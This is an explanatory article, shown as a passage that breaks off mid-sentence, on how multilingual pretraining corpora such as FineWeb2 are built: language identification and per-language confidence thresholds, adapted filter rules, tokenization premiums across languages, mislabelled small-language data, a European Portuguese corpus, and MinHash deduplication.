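# Pretraining data for multilingual language models: language balance, deduplication and quality filtering

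## How web pages become training data, and why languages are unevenly represented

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text the model processes, which can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or sometimes a single character or less. Recent pretraining runs use trillions of tokens, and much of that text comes from the public web.

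The web holds far more text in some languages than in others. Researchers call a language high-resource if it has plenty of usable text online, as French and Chinese do, and low-resource if it has little, as Swahili and Telugu do. A developer who wants one model to work in many languages has to address this imbalance long before training, starting with how they process individual pages.

### The path of one page

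A web page, such as a local news report in Swahili, becomes available as training data when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads it. Most open training corpora (bodies of text) start from Common Crawl, a free public archive released in snapshots. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Each saved page is HTML code, with menus, cookie notices and advertising around the article. An extraction program strips the code and tries to keep only the running text.

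*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents one version of the whole process, used to build a corpus in more than 1,000 languages from 96 snapshots. The pipeline drops every address on a blocklist of adult sites before extracting the text. A small classifier then labels the language of each text and gives a confidence score. A Swahili news report is dropped if its score falls below the cutoff for Swahili, and it is filed under the wrong language if the classifier mistakes it for another.

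Rule-based filters check only surface features of a text, such as how often words repeat, the average word length, the share of lines ending in punctuation, and how many of the language's most common words appear. They discard documents that fall outside set limits. These rules catch gibberish and boilerplate, but they can easily fail when applied to another language, because an average word length that is normal in German would be very unusual in Chinese.

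Deduplication groups near-identical documents and keeps one from each group, so if twenty sites reprinted the same report, only one copy remains. Developers usually leave this step for last because it takes so much computation. Penedo and colleagues moved it ahead of the filters so that they could see the finished data directly after each filtering experiment. Some developers then use a quality classifier, a model trained to score documents, and keep only the highest-scoring ones. FineWeb2 does not use a quality classifier.

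If the report is kept, the developer still has to decide how often to use it in training. The data mixture sets the share of training tokens that comes from each language and each kind of text. One full pass over a set of text is an epoch, and a language with a large share but little text goes through many epochs, so the model trains on the same documents repeatedly. When Penedo and colleagues wanted to train a Hindi model on 30 billion tokens, only two of the four older multilingual corpora they compared held enough Hindi to avoid excessive repetition. Finally, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens.

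Research on multilingual data mostly concerns what to remove, what to repeat, and how much of each language to use. These decisions affect one another. Strict filtering leaves even less text in a language that has little to begin with, so the remaining text must be repeated more often to fill the same share of training. Raising one language's share also lowers another's, and adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

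### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding or a closely related method. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) gives the example of the string "she_shakes_shoes". The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, so "sh" becomes a token. The next two merges create "_sh" and then "es". Together, the three merges shorten the string from 16 tokens to 9.

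How a tokenizer splits text depends on the sample it is trained on. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while words in a rarer language stay split into pieces. In scripts that hardly appear in the sample, one letter can take several tokens.

Churchill and Skiena compared token counts across languages using 997 sentences that professional translators had put into some 200 languages. Their tokenization premium is the number of tokens a sentence takes in a given language divided by the number its English counterpart takes, averaged over the sentences. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the premium is 1.59 for Hindi, 2.00 for Tamil, 5.91 for Amharic and 8.10 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. With the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which has half the vocabulary, the premium for Hindi was 4.83. So a large part of the premium comes from design choices,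 and OpenAI has already removed much of the premium for the bigger languages.

An unfamiliar script raises the tokenization premium, but other factors can too. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba had the highest GPT-4o premium of the languages tested, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Its diacritics and its rarity in the sample are likely reasons.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, tested newer tokenizers on 20 African languages and found a premium in every one, with a median of 1.88 on GPT-5's. His figure for Amharic is 7.4, well above Churchill and Skiena's 5.91, even though GPT-4o and GPT-5 share a vocabulary. His figure is probably higher because he counts tokens per word rather than per sentence. Amharic puts into one word what English spreads over several, so each word takes more tokens but a sentence has fewer words. Somide treats his ratio as a cost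 ratio, which overstates what users pay for languages like Amharic, and the per-sentence ratio is a better guide to that cost.

The premium also distorts data mixtures, because developers count each language's share in tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a billion tokens of Amharic carry about a sixth as much content as a billion tokens of English. Penedo and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing a tokenizer for their experiments. Llama 3's tokenizer split the average Telugu word into 10.1 tokens and the average English word into 1.4. The team chose Google's Gemma tokenizer, which split the average Telugu word into 3.5.

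### How uneven the web is

FineWeb2 grew out of FineWeb, an English corpus from the company Hugging Face. To enter FineWeb, a document had to be labeled English by a language classifier with a confidence of at least 0.65. About 40% of all documents in Common Crawl passed. The remaining 60% included every other language, along with pages too garbled to label.

Newer counts also show a large share of English. Common Crawl identifies the main language of each HTML page with a detector that covers 160 languages. English made up 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), which also cites a figure of 49.6% from W3Techs, a survey of websites. Both figures can be right because Common Crawl counts pages and W3Techs counts sites. Neither measures English's share of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

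The imbalance between languages looks somewhat different when the number of speakers is taken into account. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives the larger languages' shares of both data and speakers, and the last column here divides one share by the other.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | Share of world's speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
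|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English is by far the largest language online, but relative to its number of speakers it is less overrepresented than Japanese or German. Speakers' wealth seems to affect a language's share of the web more than their number does. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language proficiency, puts Czech at 1.15% of Common Crawl and Indonesian at 1.10%, although Czech has about 10 million speakers and Indonesian about 200 million. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, are at the bottom of its list, each with roughly one page in a million.

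The World Bank describes the same pattern by income. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the Bank's atlas of development, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. They write that other languages of high-income countries have substantial datasets, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have a "significant deficit". Mahler adds in an August 2026 World Bank blog post, *How well does AI speak your language?*, that this deficit affects even languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

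Some languages have many speakers but few web pages, partly because many of those speakers have limited internet access. According to Mahler and colleagues, a mobile package with 5 gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of an average person's budget in low-income countries. People who can barely afford to read the web presumably write little on it. Churchill and Skiena suggest that Hindi, Bengali and Urdu speakers who are online may also prefer to write in English, even as their second or third language, because it reaches more readers. Tagalog seems to be a clear example of this preference. It has roughly 80 million speakers, yet Burkert and colleagues place it in their lowest tier of resources because the Philippine web is largely in English.

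Models tend to perform worse in languages with little web text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Pretraining data alone can't account for this correlation, because the languages with the most web text also tend to get the most attention from the large labs in later stages of training. The penalty for languages with little web text is shrinking with successive model releases.

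### How developers test a choice about data

Theory offers little help in predicting which of two corpora will produce the better model, so developers train a model on each and compare them. Doing this at full size would be too expensive, so they use small models and run ablations, comparisons in which the models differ in only one choice. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.46 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), changing only the data. The architecture and tokenizer stayed the same, as did the number of tokens within each experiment, which ranged from 29 to 350 billion. They trained separate models for each of nine languages, so that no language could help or harm another: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. The results therefore show how best to process each language's text, but not how to mix languages.

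One way to compare the finished models is by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. For a text of N tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives high probability to the right tokens has a low loss. Because the average runs over tokens, losses are comparable only between models that share a tokenizer and face the same validation text. A lower loss per token in English than in Telugu tells us very little.

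The other yardstick is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Small models fail most benchmarks built for large ones, and a test on which every model guesses cannot separate good data from bad. Penedo and colleagues therefore screened 197 candidate tasks in their nine languages for four properties:

- Scores should rise during training. The rank correlation between training step and score, averaged over models, had to reach 0.5.
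- Noise should be low. They trained four models on unfiltered web text with different random seeds, and required the average score to be at least 20 times the spread between the four. Tasks in which the model writes a free answer were exempt.
- Models should beat guessing early. The best model's lead over random answers had to be at least three times the noise at the end of training.
- The order of the models should be stable from one checkpoint to the next. They found no reliable threshold for this one, so they recorded it and did not enforce it.

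The screening left 84 tasks. It was better than using whatever tests exist, but it was not strict. Two of the remaining tasks, one in Chinese and one in Swahili, fall below the 0.5 threshold for rising scores, at 0.46 and 0.44. A more important weakness is that the fourth property, consistent rankings of the models, was not enforced. On a Turkish reading test that passed, the agreement between successive rankings was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A single result on that test is almost no evidence of which corpus is better, which is a good reason to look at averages over many tasks. Arabic and Chinese each have 15 tasks to average over, while Telugu has five.

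The method's short training runs are a weakness. Penedo and colleagues found the ranking of their models so unstable in the first 15 billion tokens that they left them out when measuring stability, and many of their ablations ended at 29 billion. The comparison also misses abilities that emerge only after trillions of tokens, because the screening excludes any task that small models can't yet do.

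Small models can also mislead through their settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model of 125 million parameters on an English web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At one learning rate (the size of the adjustment a model makes at each training step) the original corpus won. At a slightly higher rate the stricter version won. They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single step:

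$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell .$$

Here η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how much a step that improves the model on the training data also improves it on the validation text. The second term depends on H and grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can overturn the ranking given by the first term alone.

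Their remedy is to train the small models at a tiny learning rate. Over 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. The result is encouraging, though even the larger model is small. Penedo and colleagues, like nearly everyone, used one ordinary learning rate for all the data they compared at a given run length. Their rankings may still be right, but small differences between datasets should be treated with some caution.

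Four of Telugu's five tasks are versions of English benchmarks, and translated tests carry over the assumptions of the culture that produced them. They can also fail to measure how well a model knows the language. As Burkert and colleagues point out, a model can answer a translated knowledge question by recalling a fact, without a grasp of the language's grammar. When they asked models to spot grammatical errors specific to each language, the best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models that translated competently often scored near chance. These scores understate the models' everyday ability because the researchers deliberately chose sentences that are hard for current models. Even so, a corpus could considerably improve a model's Telugu grammar without changing its score on a translated test.

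## FineWeb2: identifying languages and fitting filters to each one

A developer who wants text in Marathi, an Indian language with about 80 million speakers, takes the pages that a classifier has labelled as Marathi. If the labels are wrong, every later step works on the wrong text. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked how often this happens in five public datasets. Their 51 volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as code or garbled characters. Less than half of the lines were usable in 87 of the corpora, including 15 that had no usable lines.

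Three of the five datasets pair sentences with translations, and many of the failures there were bad translations. Wrong language labels are easier to see in mC4, the plain-text corpus used to train Google's mT5 models. On average across the 48 languages that the volunteers checked, 16% of its lines were in the wrong language and another 11% were not in any language. Much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

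Marathi was one of the bad cases. *UNIMAX* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 40% of mC4's Marathi documents were well-formed Marathi, while 50% were in other languages and 10% were not language. These figures come from the audit, which counted sentences, not documents. It sampled only about 100 sentences, so the true share of well-formed Marathi could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 50%.

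The faults went unnoticed partly because people used averages weighted by language size. By that measure, 93% of mC4's lines were correct, compared with 72% when every language counts equally. The weighted figure is higher because eight large European languages, which are nearly clean, supply more than 63% of the sentences. Finding the faults didn't take much skill. On one dataset, volunteers who did not speak the language agreed with speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct.

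Mislabelling can also keep good text out of a language's dataset. Only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a blog post from Data Science for Social Impact, a lab at the University of Pretoria. Mislabelling is part of the reason this share is so low. If a classifier labels a Hausa page as Arabic, or a Chichewa forum post as English, anyone collecting Hausa or Chichewa text will miss it.

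The 0.057% figure is a rough estimate at best, because it comes from automatic labels too, and Common Crawl identifies only 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. The lab also found many pages wrongly labelled as being in African languages. Of the 892,000 supposedly African pages it shortlisted, 109,062 remained after filtering, and two specialised detectors agreed on the language of each. Adding the best existing corpora brought the lab's collection to 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, but half of those languages have fewer than 100,000 tokens each.

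Newer classifiers have not solved the problem. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label lines of real web text in 109 languages, and tested eight popular identifiers on those lines and on five older test sets. No identifier did well on every kind of text. The older tests, which mostly use clean, professionally translated sentences, overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. For many small languages, the only text available to train an identifier is religious.

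Even the new test probably overestimates how accurate identifiers are. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find candidate pages, so the test leaves out text that no identifier recognises. Some lines also have no single correct label. Where several people labelled the same line, they disagreed on 3.2% of lines, and more than half of those disagreements were between varieties of Arabic.

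### Choosing an identifier

With FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues tried to handle these problems automatically, without a specialist for each language. They used one pipeline whose settings adjust to each language, and it produced 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 language-script pairs. A pair is one language in one writing system, so Standard Arabic in Arabic letters and in Latin letters counts as two pairs. The researchers tested their choices by training the small single-language models described earlier.

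Most language identifiers that developers use at this scale learn which short runs of characters are typical of each language. Bigger neural networks can be more accurate, but they are too slow and expensive for billions of pages. FT176, the identifier used for the English FineWeb, covers 176 languages, while the newer GlotLID covers 1,880.

Coverage matters because pages in a language that the identifier doesn't cover usually get the label of a similar language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a crawl in which most of the "Uyghur" text was really Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The identifier's training data had included those two languages only in Cyrillic. GlotLID should make fewer such errors because it covers more languages and treats each script separately. It also has labels for unsupported scripts and for common kinds of junk, such as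 misrendered PDFs, which would otherwise be labelled as a real language.

Penedo and colleagues compared the two identifiers by training one model per language on the text that each selected. GlotLID gave better models in higher-resource languages but slightly worse ones in lower-resource languages. This is awkward because lower-resource languages are the main reason to switch. They still chose GlotLID because it covers more languages, which seems reasonable, since an identifier can't find text in a language it has no label for.

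### A confidence threshold for each language

mC4's developers set the threshold for the identifier's confidence score at 0.7 for every language, and those of CC-100, another older corpus, set it at 0.5.

A single threshold affects languages very unevenly. When Chung and colleagues raised mC4's threshold to 0.95, they removed 6.1% of all documents, but 86% of the Welsh, 85% of the Sindhi and 84% of the Luxembourgish. Much of this text was worth removing, since the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues found that 75% of mC4's Luxembourgish lines were not language. Chung and colleagues checked several hundred examples and found clearly fewer mislabelled documents, but this check doesn't show how much genuine Welsh they lost.

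Penedo and colleagues looked for a separate threshold for each language. In each of their nine test languages they trained a series of models on 30 billion tokens, using a different threshold for each model, and noted which range of thresholds gave the best scores. Then they looked for a rule that would land in that range without any training:

$$\text{threshold} = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \operatorname{median}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}$$

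Here X is the set of confidence scores for all pages with a given label, and σ is their standard deviation. The rule sets the threshold one standard deviation below the median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

Russian gets a high threshold because GlotLID assigns high confidence scores to nearly all the pages it labels Russian. Even a threshold of 0.918 would remove only 5% of them. A page with a low score is therefore unusual and probably has something wrong with it, so removing it loses little useful text. Because the median score is high and the spread is small, the rule sets the threshold at its upper limit of 0.9.

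By contrast, half of the pages labelled Swahili score below about 0.19, so one standard deviation below the median is well under the lower limit, and the rule sets the threshold at that limit, 0.3. Even this low threshold removes 64% of the pages, most of which were presumably never Swahili. A threshold of 0.9 would remove well over 70%, probably including a lot of good text, because identifiers often give low scores even to genuine pages when a language has close relatives.

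| Language | Best-scoring thresholds | Threshold from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.883 to 0.900 | 0.881 |
| Chinese | 0.895 to 0.937 | 0.742 |
| French | 0.750 to 0.932 | 0.820 |
| Hindi | 0.483 to 0.557 | 0.683 |
| Russian | 0.800 and above | 0.900 |
| Swahili | 0.186 to 0.544 | 0.300 |
| Telugu | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Thai | 0.900 to 0.961 | 0.900 |
| Turkish | 0.866 and above | 0.875 |

The rule falls within the best range, or slightly below it, for seven of the nine languages, but it is too lenient for Chinese and too strict for Hindi. Penedo and colleagues devised the rule after seeing these results, so the table is not an independent test of it.

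The scores are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the Turkish models scored 10.9 with no threshold, 9.3 at 0.724 and 11.5 at 0.866. The choice between the last two thresholds affects only 4% of the pages, so part of the difference in score is probably due to chance. For Hindi, the best threshold beat no threshold by just 0.1 points. Swahili is the most convincing case, as its score rose from 8.8 to 10.9 at the rule's threshold.

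### Fitting the filter rules

After labelling the pages and removing duplicates, Penedo and colleagues turned to the three groups of rule-based filters used in the English FineWeb. The FineWeb quality rules check how lines end and how long they are. The Gopher quality rules, named after an older DeepMind model, check features such as word length and the share of words without letters. The Gopher repetition rules check for repeated lines and phrases.

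English filter settings for average word length and punctuation can be wrong for other languages. For example, one rule discards documents in which too many lines end without punctuation. Thai writers normally end a sentence with a space, so this rule can discard a good Thai article as if it were a navigation menu.

Penedo and colleagues excluded any setting under which a single filter would remove more than 75% of the text in one of the languages, or remove nothing. The English settings for the two groups of quality rules failed this check, so the team trained no models on data filtered with them.

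Counting words takes some preparation because languages like Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between them. The team collected word-splitting programs for as many languages as they could. For most of the others, they used the program of a closely related language, such as Italian for Sicilian.

They left some rules the same for every language, such as the requirement that a document have between 50 and 100,000 words. For the others they compared five ways of setting the threshold:

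- **English** keeps the English value.
- **MeanStd** measures how many standard deviations the English threshold lies from the English mean, and goes the same distance from the other language's mean.
- **Quantile** removes the same fraction of documents as the rule removes in English.
- **10Tail** removes the most extreme 10% of documents.
- **MedianRatio** scales the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

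An example with invented numbers shows how these methods differ. Suppose the average word length in English documents has a mean of 5 characters and a standard deviation of 1, and the English filter discards documents above 8. In another language, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The English threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, so MeanStd sets the other language's threshold at 7 + 3 × 1.5 = 11.5. If the medians are also 5 and 7, MedianRatio sets it at 8 × 7/5 = 11.2. If the English filter discards 1% of English documents, Quantile sets the threshold to discard 1% of documents in the other language. 10Tail sets it to discard 10%.

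All of these except the first need reference text to measure, and the team tried both Wikipedia and each language's own Common Crawl pages. They trained 207 models, 23 per language, on 29 billion tokens each, including models on unfiltered text. Within each group of rules, they ranked the methods by score in every language and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

| Group of rules | Winning method | Its average rank | Average rank of unfiltered text | Share of text the winner removes |
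|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb quality | 10Tail, measured on Wikipedia | 3.00 of 8 | 7.00 | 40% |
| Gopher quality | Quantile, measured on Wikipedia | 3.22 of 8 | 6.33 | 47% |
| Gopher repetition | MeanStd, measured on Common Crawl | 2.22 of 7 | 6.22 | 26% |

Unfiltered text had the worst average rank in all three groups, so filtering almost certainly helps. The choice of method seems to matter less. For the FineWeb quality rules, Quantile on Wikipedia came second with an average rank of 3.56, against 3.00 for the winner, and a gap that small over nine languages could easily be due to chance. The English settings did reasonably well on repetition, with an average rank of 4.22, probably because a page that repeats itself looks much the same in any language.

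In longer training runs of 350 billion tokens, the combined filters raised the average score in all six languages with published results. French gained the most, from 18.0 to 21.9, and Thai the least, from 11.0 to 11.9. Turkish reading comprehension, however, fell from 17.8 to 15.5.

Another rule keeps a document only if it contains at least two of the language's most common words. The rule is meant to remove gibberish and mislabelled pages, but it initially failed for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. It left 2 terabytes of supposedly Dagbani text, more than the finished corpus has for German, and most of it was English and German. The rule had removed very little because the list of common Dagbani words was full of English. The team had taken the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later. After the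 team cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

### Why small languages fill up with text from larger ones

Even an excellent language identifier can produce a nearly useless corpus, because the web has so little text in most languages. This problem is very common, and Dagbani is an extreme case of it.

Caswell and colleagues give an example. Suppose the web has 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the language we want. The identifier finds 99% of those, which is 9,900 pages. It also wrongly gives the label to 0.01% of all other pages. That is one error in 10,000, but 0.01% of 100 billion is 10 million pages. The resulting corpus has about 10 million pages, and fewer than one in a thousand is in the right language. In general, if a language makes up a share x of the web, the share of its corpus that is correct is

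$$\text{precision} = \frac{x\,r}{x\,r + (1-x)\,f},$$

where r is the fraction of genuine pages that the identifier finds, and f is the fraction of other pages that it mislabels. To get a corpus that is even half correct in this example, f would have to be about one in ten million. Ordinary tests can't detect an error rate that low, and they hide the problem further by using similar amounts of text in every language.

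Caswell and colleagues saw something close to this in a real crawl. Their identifiers scored above 90% on held-out test text, but for many lower-resource languages, people who read the crawled text found that only around 5% of it was in the right language. Half of the Oromo corpus was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because "essay" contains several letter sequences that are very common in Oromo.

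The errors are worst when a small language is closely related to a large one. Nigerian Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that an identifier will mislabel far more than 0.01% of English pages as Pidgin, and English has more pages than any other language. Raising the confidence threshold helps only to a limited extent. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a stronger neural identifier on one of the audited datasets, and the correct share of its Lingala text rose from 8% to 80%. But this also removed half of the correct sentences and left only about 3,000 sentences in total.

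Penedo and colleagues instead used lists of distinctive words, an idea that Caswell and colleagues had proposed. For each word t and language l they computed an affinity,

$$\text{affinity}(t,l) = \frac{f_{t,l}}{\sum_{l'} f_{t,l'}},$$

where f is the number of times the word occurs in a language's reference text. A word goes on a language's list if its affinity is above 0.85, meaning that at least 85% of its occurrences are in that language. A document that contains none of the listed words is probably in some other language. In about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents failed this test, and the team applied the filter to those languages.

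The lists were too strict for languages like Nigerian Pidgin, which has few words that English lacks. So the team also kept documents whose web address suggested the language, such as by containing "pidgin", "naija" or the Nigerian ending ".ng". This recovers Pidgin pages from the BBC and Wikipedia, though ".ng" must also let a good deal of Nigerian English back in.

Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

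| Language | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter works very well for Bavarian. It greatly improves the Gilaki data, but almost three quarters of the remaining text is still not Gilaki. It barely helps for Moroccan Arabic, which Penedo and colleagues attribute to that language's poor representation in GlotLID's training data. The filter could require more than one distinctive word per document, but that would need tuning by hand and might remove genuine text.

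These percentages suggest that FineWeb2's size figures overstate how much text it has in some languages. Moroccan Arabic is among the 80 largest languages in the finished corpus, with 2.4 million documents, but if the sample is typical, fewer than 100,000 of them are actually in Moroccan Arabic. The same top 80 includes Middle High German, which people stopped writing around 1500, with 506 million words. Most of that text is almost certainly mislabelled. Reading a hundred documents is a sensible check before using any of the smaller corpora.

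### How good the corpus is

Penedo and colleagues evaluated the finished FineWeb2 corpus by training models on it and on earlier multilingual corpora, including mC4, CC-100, CulturaX and HPLT. They compared the models in their nine test languages and in five others that they had not used to design the pipeline. The model trained on FineWeb2 was the best in 11 of the 14 languages.

The five new languages are the fairer test because the pipeline was not tuned on them. FineWeb2 won clearly in Japanese, with 21.8 against 18.0 for the next best corpus, and by smaller margins in Vietnamese and Italian. In German it effectively tied with HPLT's second version, finishing 0.1 points behind, and in Indonesian it lost to the same corpus by 20.3 to 22.4. So the pipeline carries over to new languages, though its record on them is less impressive. All five are big languages with plenty of text, and nobody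 has run a similar comparison for the hundreds of small languages that make FineWeb2 unusual.

Penedo and colleagues also compared FineWeb2 with corpora that other teams, often including native speakers, had built for a single language. Models trained on some of these corpora performed better than models trained on FineWeb2. An automatic pipeline is a good default, but people who know a language can still build a better corpus for it.

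For most small languages, the corpus also draws on a very narrow range of sources. In 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script pairs (70%), more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly Bible sites. The corpus has 100 documents or fewer for 642 of the pairs. A model trained on such text might learn a language's grammar and the vocabulary of scripture, but very little about how people use the language today.

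It is hard to know how far this reflects the web itself. Many languages have little online besides a Bible translation. But GlotLID was trained on Bible text for many of these languages, so it tends to pick out religious pages and may have missed forum posts and news reports. The Pretoria lab's work suggests there is more text to find. Its volunteers proposed 700 starting addresses in 34 African languages for Common Crawl to visit, and according to Data Science for Social Impact, this added 343,000 African-language pages.

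### A separate pipeline for European Portuguese

Pipelines like FineWeb2's don't separate some varieties of the same language. FineWeb2 has one label for Portuguese, and most Portuguese on the web is Brazilian. A model trained on that text will tend to write Brazilian Portuguese, which differs from the European variety in vocabulary, grammar and spelling.

Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, built a corpus for European Portuguese alone. They processed 411 terabytes from a different source, Arquivo.pt, which has archived Portugal's web since 1996. From FineWeb2 they took the GlotLID identifier, the Portuguese confidence threshold of 0.799 and the fitted filter rules. They also added their own steps, including dropping all pages whose addresses ended in ".br" or contained markers such as "/pt-br". They did not require ".pt", because many Portuguese sites use ".com" and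 similar endings.

Vinagre and colleagues' most useful addition is probably a simple cleaning step before the filters. Filters like FineWeb2's keep or reject whole documents, so a good article can fail because of the menus and repeated buttons around it. The cleaning step deletes every line with fewer than 10 letters and all but one copy of any repeated line. On a test collection, it raised the number of documents that survived filtering by 19%, from 9.19 million to 10.94 million.

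They argue that quality did not suffer, because the rescued documents still had to pass the same filters. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since the cleaning removes features that many of the filters measure. Their examples do support their claim, though. The step is not specific to Portuguese, so other developers could easily try it.

The full pipeline, which also includes duplicate removal and a quality classifier, reduced 5.4 billion archived entries to 24.6 million documents with 41 billion tokens. FineWeb2 has about 200 million Portuguese documents, so the specialised corpus has roughly an eighth as many. The token count somewhat overstates the corpus's size, because Vinagre and colleagues used the tokenizer from GPT-2, an old and mostly English model, and this tokenizer splits Portuguese into many pieces.

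Two classifiers that distinguish European from Brazilian Portuguese label 13.6% and 17.1% of the filtered text as Brazilian. Vinagre and colleagues take this as evidence that their filtering works, but they started from Portugal's archive, which was presumably already mostly European Portuguese. Without a figure for the unfiltered text, we can't tell how much the filtering contributed.

FineWeb2 tested its filters by measuring how well four existing language models predicted the discarded documents. Documents that the two groups of quality rules removed were harder to predict than the final corpus, which is consistent with those documents being poor. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it used the worst documents that each filter caught. Documents removed for repetition were the easiest of all to predict, so predictability is not a reliable measure of quality.

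A better test would be to train two models from scratch, one on this corpus and one on FineWeb2's Portuguese data, and compare how well they write European Portuguese. Vinagre and colleagues have not done this. The AMALIA model used an early version of the corpus, but only in a later stage of training, on top of an existing multilingual model.

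## Removing duplicates: what FineWeb, FineWeb2 and MixMinMatch found

Much of the text on the web is repeated. Online shops use one template for thousands of product pages, and each new Common Crawl snapshot contains many pages from the previous one. A developer who keeps every copy spends compute training on the same text repeatedly.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found duplicates in all four English datasets they examined. Repeated passages had already been removed from one of these, the web corpus C4, yet a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred 61,036 times. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on such data generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training text. Deduplication cut this share about tenfold and shrank the datasets by up to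 19%, without making the models worse at predicting new text.

Duplicates can also inflate test scores. In C4, 4.6% of validation examples had a near-copy in the training set, so a model could do well on them from memory. The same happens with benchmark questions that people have posted online. Ordinary deduplication doesn't fix this because it leaves one copy of each leaked question in the corpus. Lee and colleagues compared the training and test text and deleted the overlap from the training text.

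Deduplication does not stop memorisation completely either. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a 2022 follow-up, found that it reduced memorisation of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, but not of those that had occurred more often. This is probably because no practical method catches every near-copy, so a passage with hundreds of copies still has many left after deduplication.

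### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, but most duplicates differ in a date, a name or a menu. The usual way to find these is MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them directly. Direct comparison is hopeless at this scale, since a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the settings that they used for the English FineWeb and that many later projects copied:

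1. Split each document into words and list every run of five consecutive words, called a 5-gram. The overlap s between two documents is the number of 5-grams they share, divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two together.
2. Apply a hash function, which turns each 5-gram into an effectively random number, and keep only the smallest number for each document. Every 5-gram in the pair is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the two documents have the same minimum with probability s.
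3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
4. Divide the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket.
5. Join matching documents into clusters, and keep one document from each cluster at random. If A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and B do not match each other.

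The chance of a match follows from the fourth step. All 8 numbers in a given bucket agree with probability s⁸, so all 14 buckets fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, and

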